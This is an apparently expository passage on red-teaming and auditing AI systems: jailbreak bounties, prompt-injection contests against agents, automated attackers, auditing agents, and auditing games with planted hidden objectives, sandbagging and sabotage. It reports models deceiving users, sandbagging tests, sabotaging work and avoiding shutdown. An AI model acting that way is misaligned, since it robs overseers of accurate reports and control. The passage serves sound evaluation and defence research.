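Anthropic has continued the bounty while rebuilding the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the filters. It counts an attack as serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attackers' queries | Serious attacks | Serious attacks per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
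|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, costly filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a first check that reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

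The production version takes about a fortieth as much compute to run as the second version, and its refusal rate was measured over a month of real traffic. The improvement in robustness is less certain than the savings because serious attacks are so rare. If the production version were no better than the third, and queries were independent, 198,000 queries would still produce at most one serious attack about 48 per cent of the time. Even at the first version's rate, that would happen about 12 per cent of the time.

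The rows of the table do not come from one repeated test, because more than the filters changed between rounds. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. The guarded model also changed. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which would count in favour of the newer filters.

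Participants found four attacks that got the first version to answer all eight questions, and one that did so for the second. They found no universal jailbreak for the third, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Contests against agents

An AI agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers, and it reads material written by strangers. A *prompt injection* is an input that makes an agent break its rules or serve an attacker's purpose. An indirect injection reaches the agent through a web page, an email or another outside source. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has organised two large contests on such attacks, with support from several developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

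*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first exercise, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built from 22 models about 1.8 million times. The organisers disguised the models' names and gave the agents simulated tools in 44 scenarios, such as a medical assistant with access to patients' records. They awarded $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model. Automated judges ruled on each submission, and participants could appeal to experts at the British institute and its American counterpart.

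More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent, and every model failed in every kind of task that the attackers tried. The average success rate was 12.7 per cent when measured by user session rather than by attempt. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct ones 5.7 per cent. The researchers caution that OpenAI's o3 may have an inflated failure rate because it joined late, when participants had already had weeks to practise on the other models.

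*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest. It lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 and drew 464 participants, who attacked 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final reply to the user. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

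The participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

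In a third contest, reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), more than 500 people were invited to attack agents, some of which had added defences. The researchers also gave 29 scenarios to an automated search, which succeeded in 69 per cent of them. At least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once on each. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

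### Who tried, for what reward and for how long

A report that nobody broke a system in 3,000 hours means little unless it also describes the attackers. In Anthropic's public demonstration, one of 339 entrants found a universal jailbreak. If one person in 339 has that ability, a group of 183 people from the same pool, matching the number of active participants in the earlier bounty, has a 58 per cent chance of including nobody who could do it. The two exercises used different questions and rules, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that attackers could have failed in the bounty and succeeded in the demonstration even if the filters were equally strong.

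A few people were also responsible for much of what was found in the contests. In the second Gray Swan contest, one participant produced a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Without that person, several models would have looked safer. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version of Anthropic's filters, and the one serious success took 30 hours. One more expert could have changed that result more than another thousand hours of attempts by beginners.

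Recruitment decides whether such people take part. Anthropic selected participants for ethical judgement, which is sensible when the questions concern weapons, but this left out the people the filters are meant to stop. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants represent only some possible attackers. The group is presumably narrower still because participants must hear about the exercise, know the language it uses and be eligible for payment.

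Participants also look for whatever the prize rewards. The first bounty paid for an answer once it reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had no financial reason to improve it further. The researchers say that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Zou and colleagues rewarded the number of successes, which encourages people to reuse an attack that works, but they also gave prizes for being first to break a model, which encourages people to spread their effort across models. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, shorter attacks scored higher and the shortest in each challenge earned $200. This scoring encourages inventive attacks, but researchers learn little about long ones from it.

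A contest's stopping date affects its results even when nobody chooses it with the results in mind. In the second Gray Swan contest, attackers kept succeeding against every model at a roughly constant rate per attempt. A longer contest would probably have produced similar success rates but more successes, and it might have revealed further scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 fails. Readers can judge whether the attackers had run out of ideas if the organiser announces the end date and prizes in advance and reports when each success came.

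### How instructions steer the search

Even skilled, well-paid attackers look mainly where the organiser tells them to. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much this matters. In psychology, the framing effect is the finding that people respond differently to the same problem when it is presented differently.

The researchers first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. They compared the instructions rather than the results, and found 13 ways in which the instructions differed. Some were a single line and others ran to more than 500 words. Some asked for any bad behaviour, as Anthropic's did in 2022, while others named one area of risk and divided it into categories. Many never defined harm. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from crowdworkers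 to licensed professionals. Two exercises that nominally tested the same system for the same harm could have asked people to do almost entirely different things.

In the second part of the study, language models played the attackers in a simulation. The researchers took five real sets of instructions written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. They had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the general category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest named a particular poison.

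This produced 45 sets of instructions. A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them with a standard method. The researchers sent every attack to five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model graded the answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
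|---|---|
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Description of the harm | broad 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Worked examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the averages for detail combine different patterns. As the description became more specific, success fell from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent for autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent for physical harm. For psychological harm it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that naming a target helps the attacker to focus, but lowers success when the target is too narrow or models are heavily protected against it. Organisers therefore cannot assume that attackers will find more faults if given more precise instructions.

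To compare these effects with the choice of model, the researchers fitted a regression that gave each target model, kind of harm and set of source instructions its own baseline. A typical difference between target models (one standard deviation) changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.31. The factor was 1.24 for kinds of harm and 1.16 for source instructions, after allowing for length, detail, examples and definitions. If 17 per cent of attacks initially succeed, a factor of 1.24 raises this to about 20 per cent, and 1.31 to about 21 per cent. Feffer and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of what to look for matters nearly as much as the choice of model to test.

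The comparison is fair, but the effects are modest. The whole regression, including the differences between target models, explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The typical differences are also rough estimates, because they are based on three kinds of harm and five targets. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker still, because these features varied only between the five source documents. The sets with worked examples differed from the others in many ways, and thousands of extra attacks cannot separate those influences. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They found the same main patterns when a leading commercial model replaced the small one as attacker, and when it served as a target.

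The larger limitation is that no people took part. A human expert may ignore a clumsy instruction that a language model follows exactly, or may take a hint that the model misses, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to human exercises. The argument about coverage does not depend on those sizes. Anthropic's bounty paid only for results on ten questions about weapons, so it does not show how the model responds to, say, a suicidal user. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to publish their instructions or, where the wording could help an attacker, to describe them using the 13 dimensions.

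### What people add and what they cost

People are good at finding faults that the organiser did not think to test for. In Anthropic's first bounty, the most successful participants earned their scores mostly by exploiting the grader, giving answers that matched its marking scheme but would have been little use to someone building a weapon. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a mistake in how the company had installed the filters.

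People can also judge harm in context. Nasr and colleagues used human judges to settle appeals when automatic scoring went wrong, and the first Gray Swan contest had a similar procedure. But this judgement is limited by what the person can verify, as Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. An annotator who programs can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

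Prizes are a small part of the cost. Anthropic's first bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the first Gray Swan contest offered less than ten cents per attempt. Most participants presumably earned little or nothing. Organizers spend more on building realistic scenarios, screening applicants and checking reports. The exercises also take time, two months in the case of Anthropic's first bounty.

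Human exercises are also hard to repeat. Participants who return have learned from the last round, and new ones bring different skills. Organisers change the questions so that old answers do not spoil the test. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly contests with new scenarios and current models, which will keep the results relevant but make it harder to tell whether a change in the success rate comes from the models or the scenarios. Many successful attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same models.

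Finally, the work can distress the people who do it. Feffer and colleagues automated every attack in their simulations, but reading a selection of the results exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. They warn that people who review automated red-teaming see much the same material as people who attack models by hand.

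## Automated attacks and repeated testing

Developers can't recruit several hundred people every time they update a filter or add a document. Language models can do much of the attacking instead, which makes it practical to repeat the search for weaknesses after each change.

### One model attacks another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated attack on a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Another language model wrote half a million questions, the chatbot answered them, and a third model judged whether each answer was offensive. It flagged 18,444 answers, or 3.7 per cent. The researchers warned that a biased judging model can miss whole kinds of failure.

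Perez and colleagues also trained the question-writing model by rewarding it when the chatbot's answers were offensive. One version drew offensive answers more than 40 per cent of the time, but it kept exploiting one weakness, and 78 per cent of its questions contained the same word. Another version, with a larger penalty for drifting from its original style, wrote questions about as varied and as effective as those of paid human attackers. However, 36 per cent of the people's questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent of the models' questions. Because people and models searched differently, the researchers regarded human and automated attacks as complementary.

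Current systems usually let the attacker learn from each attempt. For the medical assistant, a tester might begin with a *seed scenario*, such as a carer who wants to give an elderly patient a second painkiller. An attacking model plays the carer and talks to the assistant, which runs with its usual guidelines and filters. A grader scores each conversation for danger. The program keeps the highest-scoring conversations, and the attacking model writes new versions of them for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a pharmacist reads the top-scoring conversations and decides which are real failures.

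The pharmacist is needed because selection also favours conversations that exploit the grader's mistakes. The whole run counts as a single trial under Kaur's rule, however many rounds it has.

### Auditing agents

A jailbreak search starts from a request the model should refuse. Auditing agents look more widely, including for behaviour no user asked for, such as lying about completed work. Anthropic released an open-source one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and an auditor model plans the test, plays the user and invents any tools and documents the scenario needs. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcripts on several dimensions so that people can read the worst ones first.

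Anthropic's pilot covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5, although Anthropic cautioned that it often speculated about being in a test. In the transcripts, some models working as agents inside invented companies tried to report wrongdoing by their employers, even when the offence was dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic varied the scenarios and found that such reports depended heavily on how much freedom the instructions gave the model and whether the company's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. The models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm.

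Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of scenarios to 181. Two auditor models ran each scenario and three judges scored every transcript, which produced 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had requested and then misdescribing it. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave.

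In the new version, Anthropic also tried to reduce *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It rewrote scenarios and added a check that sent implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. These changes reduced the measured rate of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. Several models also took less unprompted action in the more realistic scenarios, but after reading the transcripts, Anthropic thought some had overlooked the less obvious temptations. A lower score after such a change is therefore not good evidence of better behaviour.

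In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that users would see the results as neutral. The concern about neutrality was reasonable, since Anthropic's own tool had ranked an Anthropic model first. Petri's third version has an add-on, Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, that tests a model inside the coding software its customers use, with that software's real instructions and tools.

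Petri is exploratory, while its companion tool, Bloom, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). In its four stages, one agent analyses the behaviour, a second writes scenarios, a third runs the conversations and a fourth scores them from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviours, including encouraging a user's delusions and trying to avoid being shut down, with 300 conversations per model for each behaviour. In a separate test of whether four Claude models favoured themselves in decisions, Bloom reproduced Anthropic's earlier published ranking of the models.

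To check the scores against human judgement, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Rank correlation also does not measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would have the same correlation but put more conversations over the threshold of 7. Reassuringly, Opus 4.1 and the human judges agreed most consistently on the lowest and highest scores. Anthropic's announcement of Petri gave no comparable figure.

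The choice of attacker also affects the result. Gupta and colleagues gave some models artificial quirks and had different attacking models run the same scenarios against them. For one quirk, most attackers produced a gap of about six points between the altered and normal versions, while GPT-5 produced a gap of one point. A developer that switches to a new attacker needs to run it against the old target too. Otherwise the developer cannot tell whether the target improved or the attacker got worse.

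### From a test to a programme

A continuous programme specifies in advance which events lead to a retest. The health company's list might look like this.

| Event | What to test first |
|---|---|
| New model or further training | Every layer, starting with past failures |
| New or withdrawn document in the store | Questions about that document and others that cite it |
| New tool, such as appointment booking | Harmful actions that the tool makes possible |
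| New filter or grader | Stored answers, marked by both the old and new versions |
| Newly published attack | The attack itself and variations on it |
| Patient's report of a wrong answer | The same question, then similar ones |
| Three months without any of these | A fresh search by new attackers |

Each retest uses two collections of attacks. The *regression suite* contains attacks that caused past failures and shows whether an update has brought back an old fault. A *held-out set* contains kinds of attack that the engineers haven't seen or trained against, and it tests whether their repairs work more generally. Once engineers study a failure from the held-out set, that attack belongs in the regression suite and someone has to write a replacement.

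When a test finds several failures, the team ranks them by severity. In testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assessed jailbreaks first by how much prohibited behaviour they permitted, and then by how much they reduced the model's ability to do the task. The second criterion is useful because some attacks get past the model's refusals but leave it too impaired to help much.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for models released in July 2026, reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 80 years. OpenAI planned to continue the searches after release and to "reproduce, mitigate and retest" any jailbreak that people reported.

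The programme also needs a dated record, because the tests change along with the system. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier safety reports are generally not comparable with new ones, since it keeps revising its policies, graders and test questions, so it retests older models when it makes comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) received six dated amendments in its first four weeks, including a correction to health scores after the company found a misconfigured test. Raw logs are even more useful, because a later team can mark old answers with a new grader. Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models using a toolkit that logs every attempt, in a campaign that covered 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack.

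### One cycle at the health company

On 3 March the health company prepares to add a guideline on children's fever medicine to its assistant's store. The change triggers a retest before the public can use the new version.

A tester first runs the regression suite, 180 questions that earlier versions got wrong. Because the assistant can answer the same question differently each time, the tester asks each one ten times. All 1,800 answers are safe. But ten safe answers to a question are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent on that question, so the tester plans to repeat the most dangerous questions more times. None of the questions in the suite concerns the new guideline.

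An attacking model then works from 30 new scenarios about feverish children. The grader flags 14 conversations, and a pharmacist confirms five as failures. In all five, the assistant tells a parent to give a whole day's medicine in one dose. The guideline's table lists daily totals, with a note underneath to divide them by four. The software that cuts documents into searchable passages had separated the note from the table. The output filter does not block these answers because its dose limits are for adults.

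The company gives this fault its highest severity rating because it could seriously harm a child and an ordinary question can trigger it. Engineers reattach the note to the table and add children's limits to the filter. The five conversations now produce safe answers, the regression suite still passes, and a new search finds no more faults.

The next test is the held-out set, 40 questions about other guidelines written by a nurse who had no part in the repair. Three fail because an asthma guideline has lost its notes in the same way. The engineers had repaired the new document but left the faulty software in place. They correct the software, rebuild the whole store and repeat the tests. They add the nurse's questions to the regression suite, and another nurse writes a new held-out set.

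The company releases the update on 14 March. The release record lists the versions of the model, store, filter, attacking model and grader, the number of attempts, every failure and repair, and the person who approved the release. If a parent reports a wrong dose in June, the company can reconstruct the March version and check whether it already had the fault.

### When a system passes every known attack

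If the company trains the assistant on its regression suite, the assistant will probably pass it. But it may have learned either to give safe answers or only to recognise those particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, instead of a fixed list. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

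Three of the defences relied on training models against known kinds of attack. Against one of them, attacks from a standard fixed test succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Adaptive attacks on the other two succeeded in every case. Earlier research on image recognition had also found that training on a fixed collection of altered images did not protect a system from new alterations. Searching for new attacks throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack that the search could produce.

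For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack that seemed most likely to defeat it, and they assumed an attacker with ample computing power. Their results show that these defences can be broken, but provide little evidence of how hard a casual attacker would find it to break them. They also warn developers against designing defences only to withstand these adaptive attacks, since a defence that does so could still fail against a different one.

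OpenAI now generates attacks during training with GPT-Red, a model that develops new strategies by competing against the models it attacks. To test whether the resulting resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks, the company took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra from an attacking model that had not contributed to the training data. Without its external filters, Astra refused 97.3 per cent of the requests in one biological category and 91.5 per cent of those about cyberattacks. The published scores combine the familiar and unfamiliar halves. Even if every failure came from the unfamiliar half, Astra would have refused about 95 and 83 per cent of the unfamiliar attacks in those categories, so at least some of the resistance carried over.

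The comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is less informative. Sol refused 5.8 per cent of the biological requests and 59 per cent of the cyber ones, but the attacking models had designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. A fairer comparison would also include attacks designed from the start to defeat Astra.

OpenAI searched for such attacks, this time with all of Astra's safeguards in place. It first repeated old jailbreaks and found no material deterioration. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them led to a successful exploit on the company's hacking benchmark. But searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that made Astra help develop exploits. OpenAI would have missed these if it had tested only the old attacks and their variations. It added protections and continued testing them.

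### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

A system can get better at resisting known attacks while new ones remain easy to find. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported that it had found one in every system it tested, but that some systems had become much harder to break.

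UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. UK AISI did not name the systems, so they may not be successive versions of one product.

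The 40-fold difference rests on one measurement per system. Much of it could be luck, since an expert may try the right idea first or last. If the time to success follows an exponential distribution, like the waiting time for a random event, the 95 per cent interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. The need for a new attack makes a real improvement more likely than the times alone suggest. Having several experts test each system separately would give a much better estimate.

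The measure also depends on what the experts try to obtain. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk for UK AISI, gave times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer that tracked only the biological figure could report progress while the rest of its safeguards stayed weak. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, differences in models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

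Results also depend on how much access testers have. OpenAI has given the institute prototype safeguards, internal policies and the ability to switch off individual protections during tests. An expert with that access should find a jailbreak sooner than an outsider would, so a time series is only meaningful if access stays the same or each change is recorded.

Later results show how difficult it is to compare testers. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some within hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation that estimates the cost of an attack in dollars, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had blocked the specific attacks that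 UK AISI reported, so the two findings are compatible. FAR.AI's cost estimates varied more than a hundredfold across four models, with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the cheaper end. The $14,000 figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower limit, and recording it as the price of a jailbreak would make any later, longer search look like an improvement in the model.

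## Experiments with deliberately planted flaws

When a red team reports three faults, no one knows how many others it missed. Researchers can measure how often testers miss faults by planting the faults themselves. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. The share of planted faults they find is their hit rate.

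The health company could play such a game with its medical assistant by making ten copies, training four of them to recommend lower doses for Asian patients, and giving all ten to its red team in random order. If the team flags three of the faulty copies and one of the clean ones, its hit rate is 75 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 17 per cent. The faulty copies are the positive controls that Kaur asks for. The clean copies serve as negative controls, without which a team could get a perfect score by flagging every copy.

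Researchers call a model with a planted fault a *model organism*, by analogy with laboratory animals. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted the dosage bias from this example, along with two others that concern patients' sex and age.

### The hidden objective of March 2025

Most later exercises build on Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training procedure and repeat it on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

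The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these errors, but held out a few to test whether it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. The open copy exploited held-out errors too, which indicates a general aim. Finally, the researchers trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned.

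*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the original model and three found the hidden objective. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If each team had only a 25 per cent chance of success, three or more of the four would still succeed about one time in 20. The same teams could not repeat the exercise to improve the estimate, because they already knew the answer.

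The open copy was harder to audit. Two techniques that take a model out of its usual role as an assistant had exposed something about the fault in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples from the original, but both almost always failed on the copy. The two models had nominally the same fault, but their base models and later stages of training differed. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the copy exploited one of the errors. They ran no auditing game on the copy, so they do not know whether this pattern would have led a team to the fault.

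### Software in place of human teams

Researchers can restart an automated auditor from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents. One had the same task as the four human teams and solved it in 13 per cent of attempts. Its main weakness was fixing on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Pooling is difficult because somebody has to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would include at least one correct answer 75 per cent of the time.

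The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers named. In 88 per cent of runs, its test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations, looking for anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out. Anthropic had also used the hidden-objective game while developing the first agent, so that agent's score on the game may be unrepresentative.

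One planted fault cannot show which tools work in general, so AuditBench has 56 models, covering four versions of each of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. To make the four versions, Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents about the model, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each time with ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

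| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs the model's weights? | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the tester began, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Steering internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

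The improvement came from the helper model. Without it, the same three techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, slightly below plain chat. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text, the agent never did so. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them.

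The type of flaw affected detection at least as much as the tool did. Using chat alone, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in 37. In one group of models, it found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in 15 using the best tools. A developer that tested a chat-only auditor just on animal welfare would therefore overestimate its ability to find other flaws.

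### Models that hide what they can do

*Sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test, is particularly hard to detect because a sandbagging model may just look weak. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI. The red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the input contained a password, which let the red team prove that the models had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer.

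The three or four testers spent 160 person-hours on the five models. They could read answers, vary the instructions and inspect internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. They mistook all three honest models for sandbaggers and cleared one of the two actual sandbaggers, a model called Cedar, concluding that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

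In a second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They took a single correct solution to a task, trained a model on it repeatedly and measured how much its score rose. A model that already has the ability should need very little training to show it. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the testers reversed their verdict. They still classified only two of the five models correctly.

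That count depends on very small margins. To win, the testers had to give each sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and each honest model no more than 50 per cent. Their final probability was 49 per cent both for Oak, the other sandbagger, which counted as wrong, and for an honest model called Maple, which counted as right. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the testers exaggerated some of their probabilities to improve their chances of winning.

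The testers ran out of time before they could train Oak on the one kind of task where it underperformed. When the researchers did so after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13, so training may have added new ability as well as restoring hidden ability. Training also improved honest models, one of which gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Most of the models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

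Training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for finding out the most a model can do. A developer with that goal may not care whether a gain came from hidden ability or quick learning, but a regulator who wants to know whether the model has been hiding abilities needs to tell the two apart, and this method cannot reliably do so.

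### Clean models as controls

The false alarms would have gone unnoticed if every model in the game had been a sandbagger. AuditBench can't reveal such false alarms because all 56 of its models have a planted fault. Two exercises from 2026 include models without one.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, January 2026). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models, and classified all of them correctly.

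The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it summarised thousands of them, because all five models misbehaved in miscellaneous ways. Comparing the scores with those of the publicly released Claude model would have made all three saboteurs stand out, but also the two benign models.

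Five correct answers out of five is a good result, but an auditor who catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing and some stated their goal in their private reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to find.

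*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) paired each of five faulty models with a clean twin. The faults, which included laziness and failing to mention risks, appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. The researchers ran ten prompting attacks on all ten models, collecting 100 answers per attack from each. The faulty models and their twins showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates. Without the twins, an auditor might have mistaken bad answers from the faulty models for evidence of the planted faults.

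Kane and colleagues then trained each model on blatant examples of the fault while letting only a small share of its weights change. When that share was 5 per cent, every faulty model picked up the behaviour more readily than its twin, presumably because it had already partly learned it. The difference disappears if too few weights can change, because neither model learns anything, or if too many can, because both learn the behaviour.

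### What more access buys

These exercises are direct evidence on how much access testers need, because in several of them researchers examined the same models with less access and with more. One tool that requires access to a model's weights is the *introspection adapter*, an add-on that makes a model describe its own trained habits. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes planting known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a base model, then training a single add-on to make each copy report its behaviour. The add-on also works on other models derived from the same base.

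| Models under test | Result with less access | Result with more access |
|---|---|---|
| Five models in the sandbagging game | No training allowed: 1 classified correctly | Training allowed: 2 classified correctly |
| 56 AuditBench models | Best tool that needs no weights: 58.0% | Introspection adapter: 59% |
| Open copy of the March 2025 model | Questions alone: 2 of 52 habits admitted | Introspection adapter: 16 of 52 |
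| Kane and colleagues' five pairs | Ten prompting attacks: no pair separated | Limited training: all five separated |

Being allowed to train a model has the clearest benefit. Training exposed Cedar after 160 hours of other work had failed, and it distinguished between paired models that looked identical from outside. The sandbagging testers also had 80 extra hours in their second phase, but they changed their minds about Cedar because of the training results. A developer could grant this kind of access without giving away the weights. Some companies already let customers fine-tune models through an online service, and Kane and colleagues suggest that such services could be adapted for their method.

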